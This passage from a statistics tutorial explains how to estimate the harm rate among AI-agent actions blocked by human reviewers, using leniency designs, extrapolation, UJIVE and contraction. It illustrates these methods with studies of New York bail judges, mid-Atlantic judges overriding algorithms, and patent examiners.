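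| Real differences in strictness | p(j) ≠ p(k) for at least one pair of reviewers who each handle a fair share of the actions | Some reviewers approve more of the same mixture than others |
| Exclusion | Y(approve, j) = Y(approve, k) and Y(block, j) = Y(block, k) for every action | An approved action does the same thing whoever approved it, and likewise for a blocked one |
| Monotonicity | If p(j) > p(k), then D(j) ≥ D(k) for every action | A stricter reviewer blocks everything a more lenient one would block, and more |

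Each assumption has a job in the calculation. Because of random assignment and exclusion, the harms per action on the lenient reviewer's record equal the average of D(lenient) × Y(approve) over all actions, and not just over the ones that happened to reach that reviewer. The same holds for the strict reviewer. Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of:

[D(lenient) − D(strict)] × Y(approve)

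Under monotonicity, the bracket equals 1 for actions that only the lenient reviewer would approve and 0 for all others. The difference in harms is therefore the number of harmful actions on which the reviewers disagree, and the difference in approvals is the total number on which they disagree. Dividing the first by the second gives the harm rate among those actions. This ratio is undefined if the reviewers are equally strict, because the difference in approvals is then zero.

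Without monotonicity, the bracket equals −1 for any action that only the strict reviewer would approve, and harms from such actions cancel harms from actions that only the lenient reviewer would approve. Monotonicity is a demanding assumption. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to all reviewers ranking the actions in the same order of risk and differing only in how much risk they allow. That condition fails if some reviewers are better than others at recognizing danger.

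Random assignment often holds only within groups. The US Patent Office sends each application to a team of specialists in its technology, and many teams then allocate applications by the last digit of the serial number. An analyst should therefore compare examiners only with others in the same team and year. Even when assignment is random, exclusion can fail because a reviewer affects the outcome by some means other than the decision. A slow examiner leaves a startup uncertain for longer, which could affect its later inventions whether or not it gets the patent. Similarly, a reviewer can change the outcome by rewriting an AI agent's command before approving it.

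### Beyond the most lenient reviewer

Under the four assumptions, the company can now estimate the harm among 800 of the strict reviewer's 1,000 blocks. The middle reviewer would have approved 500 of them, of which 40 were harmful. The lenient reviewer would have approved another 300, of which 40 were harmful. The lenient reviewer would also have blocked the remaining 200, so no log contains their outcomes.

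To estimate how many of the 200 are harmful, an analyst has to extend the trend. If all 10,000 actions are ranked by how willing reviewers are to approve them, from most to least, the group of 500 is centered on position 9,250 and the group of 300 on position 9,650. Over those 400 positions, the harm rate rises 5.3 percentage points, from 8% to 13.3%. The last 200 are centered on position 9,900, 250 positions later. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, it increases by another 3.3 points, to 16.7%. About 33 of the last 200 would then be harmful, and about 153 of all 10,000.

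The analyst might instead suppose that the harm rate levels off at 13.3%, which gives about 27 harmful actions among the last 200 and 147 in all. The rate might also rise sharply, because a reviewer who blocks only 2% of actions may be blocking just those that anyone would recognize as dangerous, such as a command to erase the customer database. If 60% of the last 200 are harmful, there are 240 harmful actions in all.

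As before, each possible total implies a detection rate for each reviewer.

| Assumed harm rate among the last 200 | Harmful actions per 10,000 | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (lowest possible) | 120 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 13.3% (level) | 147 | 18% | 45% | 73% |
| 16.7% (straight line) | 153 | 22% | 48% | 74% |
| 60% (steep curve) | 240 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 100% (highest possible) | 320 | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |

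All five rows fit the three logs equally well. The data end at the lenient reviewer's 9,800 approvals, and the analyst chooses the shape of the curve after that. The choice matters most for the lenient reviewer, because all the harmful actions this reviewer blocked are among the last 200. It matters less for the strict reviewer, who is known to have blocked 80 harmful actions outside those 200.

Estimates from real counts would also vary by chance. If each reviewer had seen only 10,000 actions, chance could easily explain the rise from 8% to 13.3%, since its standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) is about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the straight-line estimate of 16.7% would run from about 0 to 33%, even assuming that a straight line is the right shape.

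### Bail judges in New York City

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) had to extrapolate in the same way in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They asked whether judges in New York City released white defendants more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk. They therefore needed the average risk in each group, including the defendants whom judges detained. If a "supremely lenient" judge released nearly everyone in a group, the misconduct rate among those released would be very close to the group's average risk. No such judge exists, so they extrapolated from the most lenient judges they had.

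Their data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges who worked in rotation. Judges released 73% of defendants. The researchers counted it as misconduct if a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime before the case ended. They compared judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same kind of shift in the same month. For each judge and each group of defendants, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share released. They then fitted a line or curve through the points and read off its value at 100% released.

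They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a "local" line that gives most weight to the most lenient judges. They also fitted a model of judges' decisions in which judges differ in both leniency and skill. The table shows each estimate of average risk and the misconduct rate it implies among detained defendants, given the citywide release rates.

| Method | White, all defendants | White, detained only | Black, all defendants | Black, detained only |
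|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits without extrapolation | 20.4–43.7% | 0–100% | 23.1–53.6% | 0–100% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 49% | 39.4% | 54% |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 58% | 40.0% | 55% |
| Local line | 34.6% | 61% | 43.6% | 67% |
| Model of judges' decisions | 39.1% | 80% | 44.1% | 69% |

Among released defendants, the misconduct rate was 26.6% for white defendants and 33.2% for Black defendants. Both rates are below every method's estimate of average risk for the group, which implies that judges detained people who were riskier than average, but how much riskier depends on the method. The estimates of average risk for white defendants span 7 percentage points, although none has a standard error above 2.1 points. Standard errors measure chance variation assuming the chosen shape is right, so they leave out uncertainty about the shape. The implied misconduct rate among detained white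 defendants, which corresponds to the harm rate among blocked actions, ranges from 49% to 80%.

By these figures, judges detained 36% to 48% of the white defendants who would have committed misconduct and 41% to 48% of the Black defendants who would have.

The researchers tested their extrapolation on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate from recorded characteristics for every defendant, including detained ones. They extrapolated the average prediction from released defendants alone and compared it with the true average for all defendants. The local line came close in both groups, although its 95% confidence interval narrowly missed the true figure for white defendants. This is good evidence that the curves extrapolate accurately for the part of risk that appears in the records, but it can't show that they do equally well for risk factors that judges noticed but nobody recorded.

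The paper's main conclusion depends much less on the shape. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants in comparable courtrooms and shifts. Between defendants of equal risk, 4.2 points of this gap remain with the local line and 5.4 with the straight line or the quadratic. If the risk of white defendants was 34.6%, the risk of Black defendants would have to be 51.6%, well above any of the estimates, for the gap between equally risky defendants to disappear. A company may likewise be unsure of its reviewers' detection rates but fairly sure of some comparison between them.

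Fitting marginal harm rates requires monotonicity, but fitting the harm rate among all approved actions, as Arnold and colleagues did, does not. The straight line is correct even if judges rank defendants differently, provided that lenient judges are on average as skilled as strict ones. But the choice of what to fit can change the estimate. For our three reviewers, the harm rates among approved actions are 0.44%, 0.84% and 1.22%. The best-fitting straight line reaches 1.38% at full approval, or 138 harmful actions per 10,000. That would mean only 9% of the last 200 actions are harmful, a lower rate than among the 300 before them, which is hard to believe. A quadratic curve through the same three points gives 154 harmful actions.

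The same approach works for automatic rules. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021) show that discrimination by an algorithm can be measured from four statistical averages, which they estimate by extrapolating across judges. They found that both a machine-learning algorithm and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants in New York, even though neither had race in its training data. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), by the same researchers, uses the assignment of judges to build new algorithms that remove this discrimination. The new algorithms also predict misconduct more accurately, because they correct for the missing outcomes.

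### Estimating strictness from the log

So far we have treated each reviewer's approval rate as known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate it from the reviewer's decisions, and the obvious method causes problems when there are many reviewers with few cases each.

If every reviewer handled exactly one action, each reviewer's measured approval rate would be either 0% or 100%. Comparing "lenient" with "strict" reviewers would then be the same as comparing approved actions with blocked ones, which the leniency design is meant to avoid. With ten actions per reviewer, the problem is milder but still serious, since each decision moves the measured rate by ten percentage points.

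For agents, this error makes blocked actions look safer than they are. Suppose the company has thousands of reviewers, a third like our lenient reviewer, a third like the middle one and a third like the strict one. With unlimited data, the standard method would give a marginal harm rate of 9.8%. This is the average of the three pairwise comparisons (8%, 13.3% and, for strict against lenient, 10%), each weighted by the square of the gap between the pair's approval rates. With limited data, the estimate falls towards 0.85%, the harm rate among all approved actions.

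| Actions per reviewer | Marginal harm rate, with each action's own decision included |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.4% |
| Unlimited | 9.8% |

Hiring more reviewers who each handle ten actions would not help. The estimate would become more precise, but it would settle on 2.2%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb that this bias is roughly the bias of the naive comparison divided by the expected F statistic. The F statistic compares how much approval rates vary between reviewers with how much they would vary by chance if all reviewers were equally strict. If F is 1, the differences look like pure chance, and the method does no better than the naive comparison. With 100 actions per reviewer in our example, F is about 3, so about a third of the naive bias remains.

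The remedy is to measure the reviewer's leniency for each action from all the *other* actions that reviewer handled. The action's own decision then no longer affects the measure, and the estimate centers on 9.8% however few actions each reviewer has, though it will be noisy if they have very few.

Leaving out an action is harder when assignment is random only within teams. A reviewer who approves 90% of actions is lenient in a team that averages 85% and strict in one that averages 98%, so the analyst has to subtract the team's average. If that average includes the action in question, the decision on that action re-enters the calculation with the opposite sign, and the estimate can be wrong in the other direction. An older leave-one-out method has this flaw. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the "unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator" (UJIVE), which estimates each reviewer's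 leniency relative to the team without using the action in question.

Several related actions may also reach a reviewer together. If the reviewer on duty handles every request made during a shift, the analyst should leave out the whole shift when measuring that reviewer's strictness, and cluster standard errors by shift. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that this reasoning never justifies clustering by reviewer, as some researchers do.

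Chyn and colleagues advise against the common practice of discarding a leniency design when F falls below 10, because selecting results in this way can make the distortion worse. They suggest checking only that the leave-one-out measure is positively related to approval, meaning that reviewers who approved more of their other cases were also more likely to approve this one.

### The checklist and the patent examiners

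Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues end with a five-step checklist and apply it to an earlier study of US startups by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist. Examiners approved 65% of the 32,514 first-time patent applications in the data. Patents are easier to study than blocked actions in one respect, because researchers can still observe what happens to a startup that doesn't get a patent.

The checklist begins with how cases reach examiners. This determines which examiners an analyst may compare and whether to calculate standard errors by case or by group. For the patent applications, the researchers compared examiners within the same team and year and treated each application as separately assigned.

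To check that lenient and strict examiners received similar cases, the researchers repeated the main calculation but replaced the outcome with something fixed before the examiner was chosen, such as earlier rounds of venture capital. An examiner's leniency can't affect the past, so the result should be close to zero if the cases were similar. Of eight characteristics, only one differed by more than chance would usually explain. But the two that come closest to measuring an application's quality, whether the European and Japanese patent offices approved it, were available for only 3,287 and 1,206 applications. Their standard errors are 21 and 126 percentage points, so the check could have missed a large imbalance in quality.

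The third step is to estimate the effect with UJIVE and compare the result with estimates from simpler methods. The table shows how much patent approval raised the chance of two later events, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Startup files another application | Startup wins another patent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison of approved and rejected | 23.4 (0.6) | 22.3 (0.5) |
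| Examiners, own case included | 23.2 (1.6) | 24.0 (1.4) |
| Examiners, UJIVE | 17.3 (5.5) | 25.9 (5.0) |

Including a case's own decision pulled the estimates towards the naive ones for five of the six outcomes, as the theory predicts. It also made the standard errors three to four times too small. With the correct standard errors, the UJIVE estimates are too imprecise to rule out the naive ones. Even with more than 32,000 cases, the design shows clearly that patents lead to further patenting, but not whether the naive comparison got the size of that effect wrong.

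Fourth, the analyst looks for signs that monotonicity has failed. A share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so an estimate outside that range means something is wrong. If the lenient reviewer in our example had 70 missed harms, fewer than the middle reviewer's 80, the marginal harm rate would be negative, which is impossible for any set of 300 extra approvals. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) develops a formal test based on a similar idea and applies it to pre-trial release in Miami. The patent data passed the check in the manual, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that this check will probably detect only gross violations.

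The last step is to find out what kinds of cases the reviewers disagree about, which an analyst can do by counting a recorded feature instead of harms. If the lenient reviewer approves 30 more commands that touch the customer database than the middle reviewer, then 30 of the 300 marginal actions touch it. In the patent data, the applications on which examiners disagreed looked much like the rest, and the researchers conclude that their result probably applies to first-time applicants in general.

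This step is especially useful for extrapolation because the log contains descriptions of the last 200 actions but not their outcomes. If 10% of the marginal 300 touch the customer database but 75% of the last 200 do, it would be unwise to assume that both groups have the same harm rate. If the two groups look alike, a level or gently rising line is easier to defend, although the groups may still differ in ways the log doesn't record.

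### When several reviewers reveal a rule's error rate exactly

We can avoid extrapolating if we make another assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives the conditions under which a log with several reviewers determines the exact error rate of a classifier, which is any rule that predicts from recorded features whether an action is harmful. Suppose we knew that 2% of commands to delete temporary files and 30% of commands to copy passwords were harmful. A rule that approved all the deletions and blocked all the copies would misclassify 2% of the deletions and 70% of the copies. We could calculate the error rate of any other rule in the same way, so the task is to learn the harm rate for each kind of action.

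The paper estimates that rate by the ratio we have already met, extra harms divided by extra approvals, calculated separately for each kind of action. In effect, it uses the marginal harm rate as the harm rate for every action of that kind. Besides random assignment, exclusion and real differences in strictness, this requires that reviewers have some chance of approving every sort of action, and one further condition:

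Cov( Cov(D, Z | X, U), P(harm | X, U) | X ) = 0

Here D is the decision, Z is the reviewer, X is the recorded features, and U is everything relevant that is missing from the log. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The inner covariance measures how much the decision depends on the reviewer. The condition therefore means that among actions with the same recorded features, the ones reviewers disagree about most are neither more nor less dangerous than the others. The paper proves that the ratio gives the right answer if and only if this condition holds.

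It describes three situations in which the condition holds. In the first, the log contains everything that helps predict harm. In the second, the unrecorded facts that influence reviewers are unrelated to those that make actions harmful. For example, reviewers might block more when they are tired, while harm depends on software faults that nobody can see. In the third, unrecorded information changes every reviewer's chance of approving by the same amount. If a colleague's warning lowers the lenient reviewer's chance of approving from 98% to 68%, it must also lower the strict reviewer's from 90% to 60%, so the gap stays at 8 percentage points.

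None of these is likely for a good reviewer of agents, who is useful partly for noticing dangers that the log leaves out. If a warning were alarming enough to make both reviewers block nearly everything, their block rates would be almost the same, and the condition would probably fail. In the earlier example of such a failure, the ratio for the strict and lenient reviewers implied 1,000 harmful actions per 10,000, but the logs were consistent with at most 320.

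If the condition fails, the company again has only upper and lower limits, but it can often tighten them by calculating them separately for each kind of action. Suppose that 1,000 of each reviewer's 10,000 actions are network requests, and that the lenient reviewer is wary of these while the strict one isn't.

| Kind of action | Lenient: missed harms, blocks | Strict: missed harms, blocks | Limits on harmful actions |
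|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests | 20, 150 | 25, 50 | 25 to 75 |
| Everything else | 100, 50 | 15, 950 | 100 to 150 |

The reviewers' totals are the same as before, but the limits on the number of harmful actions are now 125 and 225 instead of 120 and 320. The limits for network requests come from the strict reviewer's log, and the rest come from the lenient reviewer's log. These reviewers violate monotonicity because the strict one approves network requests that the lenient one would block. Marginal harm rates would therefore be unreliable, but the limits remain valid, and the disagreement makes them narrower.

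An analyst can narrow the limits further by setting a defensible ceiling on the share of blocked actions that are harmful. If at most half of the lenient reviewer's 200 blocked actions could be harmful, the upper limit in the main example falls from 320 to 220. The paper allows for such ceilings but doesn't use any in its experiments. In its test on home loans, models trained on the limits predicted repayment better than models trained on the exact formula, even when the simulated loan officers met the formula's condition. The researchers suggest that the exact formula did worse because the ratio is hard to estimate when it involves dividing by a difference in approval rates that may be small.

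## Testing an automatic reviewer on a lenient reviewer's approvals

The company can test whether a new classifier would do better than the strict reviewer without knowing the harm rate for every kind of action. It can run the classifier on the actions that the lenient reviewer approved, since all of those have recorded outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced this method, called contraction, to compare predictive models with human decision-makers without estimating what would have happened in any blocked case.

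### How contraction works

Contraction needs a classifier that gives each action a risk score, so that an analyst can make it as strict as the comparison requires. The steps are:

1. Choose the reviewer with the highest approval rate.
2. Keep the actions that this reviewer approved, with their outcomes.
3. Rank them by the classifier's risk score.
4. Block the riskiest until the share of actions still approved equals the stricter reviewer's approval rate.
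5. Count the harms that remain, divide by all the actions the lenient reviewer received, and compare the result with the stricter reviewer's missed harms per action.

The strict reviewer in our example approved 90% of actions. The lenient reviewer had already blocked 200, so the classifier has to block 800 more:

further blocks = (1 − target approval rate) × actions received − actions already blocked

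Suppose that 90 of those 800 did harm. Of the lenient reviewer's 120 missed harms, 30 remain.

| | Approved | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9,800 | 120 |
| Lenient reviewer, then 800 blocks at random | 9,000 | 110 |
| Lenient reviewer, then 800 blocks by the classifier | 9,000 | 30 |
| Strict reviewer | 9,000 | 40 |

The last two rows have the same number of approvals, so we can compare them without deciding how bad a false block is relative to a missed harm. The classifier leaves 8,970 harmless actions approved and the strict reviewer 8,960, so the classifier's row has 10 fewer missed harms and 10 fewer false blocks.

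These figures describe a sequence in which the lenient reviewer checks each action first and the classifier then blocks the riskiest of the approved actions. The company could use this arrangement. Every action that the pair approves has a recorded outcome, so the comparison with the strict reviewer needs only random assignment and exclusion. But the lenient reviewer might read less carefully if they knew that a classifier would check their approvals, and the company can't estimate this effect from the old log.

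### When the classifier works alone

Companies will more often want the classifier to replace a reviewer than to run after one. Contraction then relies on the unstated assumption that the classifier would also have blocked all 200 actions the lenient reviewer blocked.

Suppose the classifier would have approved 50 of the actions the lenient reviewer blocked. To keep its total at 9,000 approvals, it must block another 50 of the lenient reviewer's approvals, 850 in all. If 3 of those extra 50 did harm, the classifier has 27 recorded missed harms among 8,950 approvals. The other 50 actions never ran, so any number of them might have done harm, and the classifier's true total is between 27 and 77. The strict reviewer's 40 is within that range, so the classifier may be no better than the strict reviewer.

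The classifier stays ahead if fewer than 13 of the 50 (26%) are harmful. If they are harmful at the same rate as the actions on which the middle and lenient reviewers disagree (13.3%), its total is about 34 and it stays ahead. If 60% are harmful, its total is 57 and it falls behind. The harm rate is hard to guess because the classifier rated these actions fairly safe, yet a reviewer who blocks only one action in fifty refused them. The reviewer may have seen a colleague's warning that isn't in the log, or may have been careless.

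Analysts don't have to assume that the classifier and the lenient reviewer agree, because they can run the classifier on the 200 blocked actions and count. If the classifier would block a share *a* of them, then contraction's figure for missed harms per action is wrong by at most:

(1 − a) × lenient reviewer's block rate

Here *a* is 75% and the block rate is 2%, so the error is at most 0.5%, or 50 harms in 10,000 actions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes earlier uses of several decision-makers as largely heuristic. That description seems fair for contraction when an analyst reports only the figure of 30 for a classifier that will work alone. Reporting the range, or the tighter bounds that come from combining several reviewers' logs, avoids the problem.

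The formula also shows why the lenient reviewer's approval rate matters. A reviewer who approves 98% of actions leaves at most 2% of outcomes unseen, compared with up to 20% for one who approves 80%. Contraction can only remove approvals, so it can't test a classifier at a higher approval rate than the most lenient reviewer's. For example, if no reviewer approves more than 98% of actions, it can't evaluate a classifier that would approve 99%.

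The rarer the harm, the less error is tolerable. In bail, where roughly one defendant in ten misses a court date, an error of half a percentage point would hardly matter. For the company's agents, the same error would be five times the classifier's lead over the strict reviewer, which is 0.1% of actions.

Contraction also needs the lenient reviewer to have handled many actions. If the classifier has 30 missed harms against 40, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 26 fewer for the classifier to 6 more. Each reviewer would have to handle about 27,000 actions for a lead of this size to reach statistical significance. Where a company has many reviewers with small caseloads, picking the most lenient one adds another bias, because that reviewer may have the highest approval rate partly from receiving an unusually safe batch. This would also make the classifier look better than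 it is. Pooling several lenient reviewers reduces this problem.

### Bail judges and an algorithm in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction to test whether an algorithm could outperform New York City judges at choosing which defendants to detain. They started with 1.46 million cases from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 involved a pretrial release decision. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final check, trained their algorithm on 443,751 and tested it on the remaining 110,938.

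The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date. New York law let judges consider only that risk. The paper calls a missed court date a "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures about crime in New York are about missed court dates.

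Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. They released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. These figures alone don't show whether the judges misjudged the risk or recognized it and accepted it because they considered jail so harmful.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should detain the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. As in the study by Arnold and colleagues, the judge assigned to a case depended largely on who was working. The researchers grouped cases by courthouse, month and day of the week, and found that lenient and strict judges within a group received similar defendants on average. They used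 the 577 groups with at least five judges and divided the judges in each into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. Compared with that fifth, the next released 6.6 percentage points fewer and the strictest released 22.3 points fewer.

The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest were spread across the risk distribution. The table shows how much worse this made the outcomes, starting from the defendants whom the most lenient fifth released.

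| Who chooses the extra detentions | Fall in missed court dates if detention rises 6.6 points | Rise in detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Second fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Algorithm that imitates judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Algorithm that predicts missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

On average, the four stricter groups of judges detained 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by detaining 13 points more.

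Kleinberg and colleagues trained the second algorithm, shown in the middle row of the table, only to predict whether judges would detain someone. It had no data on what defendants did afterwards, yet it still chose better than the judges. A judge's decision depends on the file and on other things, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. The algorithm reproduces only the part of the decision that the file can predict, so its success suggests that the other influences made the judges' decisions worse on average. Algorithms trained to imitate a single judge also did better than the judges, so averaging many judges' opinions doesn't fully explain the result.

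Contraction tests the algorithm together with the lenient judges, so a good result may be due to the judges. If they were unusually good at spotting dangers that the file doesn't show, the people they released would be safer than people with similar files whom other judges released. The researchers therefore trained an algorithm on the lenient judges' releases alone and used it to predict outcomes for the stricter judges' releases. If the lenient judges had this skill, the algorithm should have underestimated the risk of those releases, but its predictions were about right for every group of judges.

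### Replacing the judges altogether

An algorithm that made every decision would release some of the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so contraction can't evaluate it. The researchers instead filled in each missing outcome using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the algorithm would cut missed court dates by 24.7% without detaining more people, or could reduce the share of defendants detained from 26.4% to 15.4% without increasing missed court dates.

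These are the study's most striking figures, but they depend on the assumption that judges know nothing relevant beyond what is in the records. Methods that fill in missing outcomes usually make this assumption.

The researchers also tried a much more pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would detain would have missed a court date if released. Under that assumption, the algorithm still reduced missed court dates by about 14% (58% of its original reduction) and detention by about 19% (44% of its original reduction). Most of its advantage comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record.

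Even this isn't the worst possible case, because the calculation still relies on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records for anyone a lenient judge would release but a stricter one would not. The comparison across judges gives that some support. Suppose lenient judges release everyone strict judges would, and more. If people with the same record miss court equally often whichever kind of judge released them, then the extra people lenient judges release must also miss court at that rate.

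A repeat of the study with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties found smaller gains, either 18.8% less crime at the same release rate or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate. "Crime" in these data includes new arrests. The data don't include the judges' identities, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones, and the estimates depend on the filled-in outcomes.

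### Goals the algorithm doesn't measure

An algorithm can predict missed court dates better than judges and still make worse decisions if the judges also had other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. It could easily occur with AI agents too. A classifier trained to prevent lost files might seem better than a reviewer who also blocks actions that would expose customers' data.

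The algorithm also did better than the judges on violent crime, which they might care about more than missed court dates. Though trained only on missed court dates, it reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the judges' release rate. Training it on those three crimes instead would have cut arrests for them by 57.3%, and it would still have done better than the judges on missed court dates.

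Judges might also be trying to avoid racial disparities. Members of racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of people jailed under the judges' decisions and would make up 90.1% under the algorithm's. When the researchers required the algorithm to detain no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. The results also held when they limited the algorithm to the city's actual release rate in each quarter, in case full jails had forced judges to release people they considered dangerous.

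These checks cover only goals recorded in the data. To account for other goals, the researchers used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their own goals would have ignored the guidelines, so the difference suggests that the judges had been making mistakes.

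This is weak evidence, because people may follow a recommendation for other reasons. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if it was recommended. The Philadelphia judges could have changed their decisions for that reason without learning anything about risk.

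### Judges who override an algorithm

The New York simulations assume that judges do whatever the algorithm recommends. Real judges often override it, and those overrides could be mistakes or good use of information the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured which was more common in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest.

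The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates are for released defendants, and misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. The release rates have to match because a judge may override the algorithm just to be stricter. Suppose the company's classifier would by default approve 9,500 actions and miss 60 harms, and a reviewer who can override it approves 9,000 and misses 40. If the classifier would miss only 30 harms when set to approve 9,000, the reviewer missed fewer harms than the default classifier only by blocking more actions, and the overrides made the choice of which actions to approve worse.

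The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so some of the misconduct it would have allowed is unobserved. Angelova and colleagues estimated the algorithm's misconduct rate by extrapolating across judges, much as Arnold and colleagues did to estimate the average risk of all defendants. But they used only people whose scores were below a cutoff, and repeated this for many cutoffs to cover the range of judges' release rates. For the company's classifier, the cutoff would select the 9,000 actions that the classifier rates safest. The lenient reviewer approved 8,950 of them, so the extrapolation has to cover only the other 50, rather than 200 as before.

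On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

A reviewer can do well in that last comparison and still do worse than the classifier. Suppose the classifier approves 9,000 actions, 30 of them harmful, and blocks 1,000, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer who swaps 300 approvals for 300 blocks at random would remove about 1 harmful action from the approved group and add about 30, leaving about 59. A reviewer who approves 40 harmful actions does much better than that, but still worse than the classifier. Most of the judges in this study did no better than random swaps.

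The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers ignored the random assignment of judges and made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Their main result was similar when they used straight-line or local extrapolations, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone beyond. The pattern also held for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately, so the judges who seemed worse were probably not just concentrating on one kind of misconduct.

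### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm resembled the others in age, politics, experience and how many people they released, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so you couldn't tell which group a reviewer belonged to by counting their overrides.

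The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. Like the New York researchers, Angelova and colleagues built imitations of the judges' decisions. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that what they noticed outside the algorithm's data was useful. The other judges did worse than theirs.

Those other judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to recent events, becoming more likely to detain unrelated people with low risk scores after one defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offense. In a survey, they gave more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues also reported that the less accurate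 judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, and that the better judges generally narrowed it.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from something other than better prediction. They were much more likely to order addiction treatment or counseling as a condition of release. If treatment prevented some misconduct, these judges changed how released defendants behaved as well as choosing whom to release, which violates the exclusion restriction. Similarly, a reviewer who rewrites a command before approving it can prevent harm without being better at recognizing danger.

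A company could in principle let only its best reviewers override the classifier. Suppose it has ten reviewers, who each approve 9,000 of every 10,000 actions. With overrides, nine of them miss 41 harms each and the tenth misses 20, while the classifier alone would miss 30. Letting everyone override gives an average of 38.9 missed harms, banning overrides gives 30, and letting only the tenth reviewer override gives 29. Nearly all of the reduction from 38.9 to 29 comes from stopping the other nine from overriding. The company would also find it hard to identify the tenth reviewer, because a difference between 20 and 30 harms in 10,000 actions could easily be chance.

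### Why giving judges the score may not help

In the Dane County trial, showing judges a risk score produced no significant change in their errors. This is consistent with the evidence that algorithms choose better than most judges, because the studies make different comparisons. The trial compared judges who saw a score with judges who didn't, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who saw a score with the score alone. Suppose the strict reviewer misses 40 harms with or without the classifier's advice, and the classifier alone would miss 30 at the same approval rate. A trial of the advice would correctly show no benefit, and a study of overrides would correctly show that they led to 10 more missed harms. This happens if the reviewer ignores the advice where it would have helped, or if the advice causes as many misses as it prevents.

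The trial also found that the Dane County score, used alone, would have made more false blocks than the judge, and the data didn't show it to be better overall. One likely reason is that the researchers tested the score at its official cutoff, where it would have required cash bail much more often than the judge did. A rule that blocks much more will usually make more false blocks, even if it ranks cases well. Suppose the company set its classifier to block 1,500 of every 10,000 actions. At most 320 of the 10,000 are harmful, so at least 1,180 of the blocks would be false, compared with at most 920 for the strict reviewer.

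The places, scores and judges also differ, and the Dane County analysis used bounds where the other study extrapolated. Even with identical data, the two comparisons could favor different sides. Matching release rates shows who ranks cases better, but a company that installs a classifier also has to choose a cutoff, and the harm from a bad cutoff can outweigh the benefit of better ranking.

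## When reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness

Marginal harm rates depend on monotonicity, which fails when reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness. A strict but less skilled reviewer may approve some actions that a more lenient one would block. Among the judges who overrode an algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, those who did better than the algorithm released about as many people as the others, so the judges differed in skill and not only in strictness.

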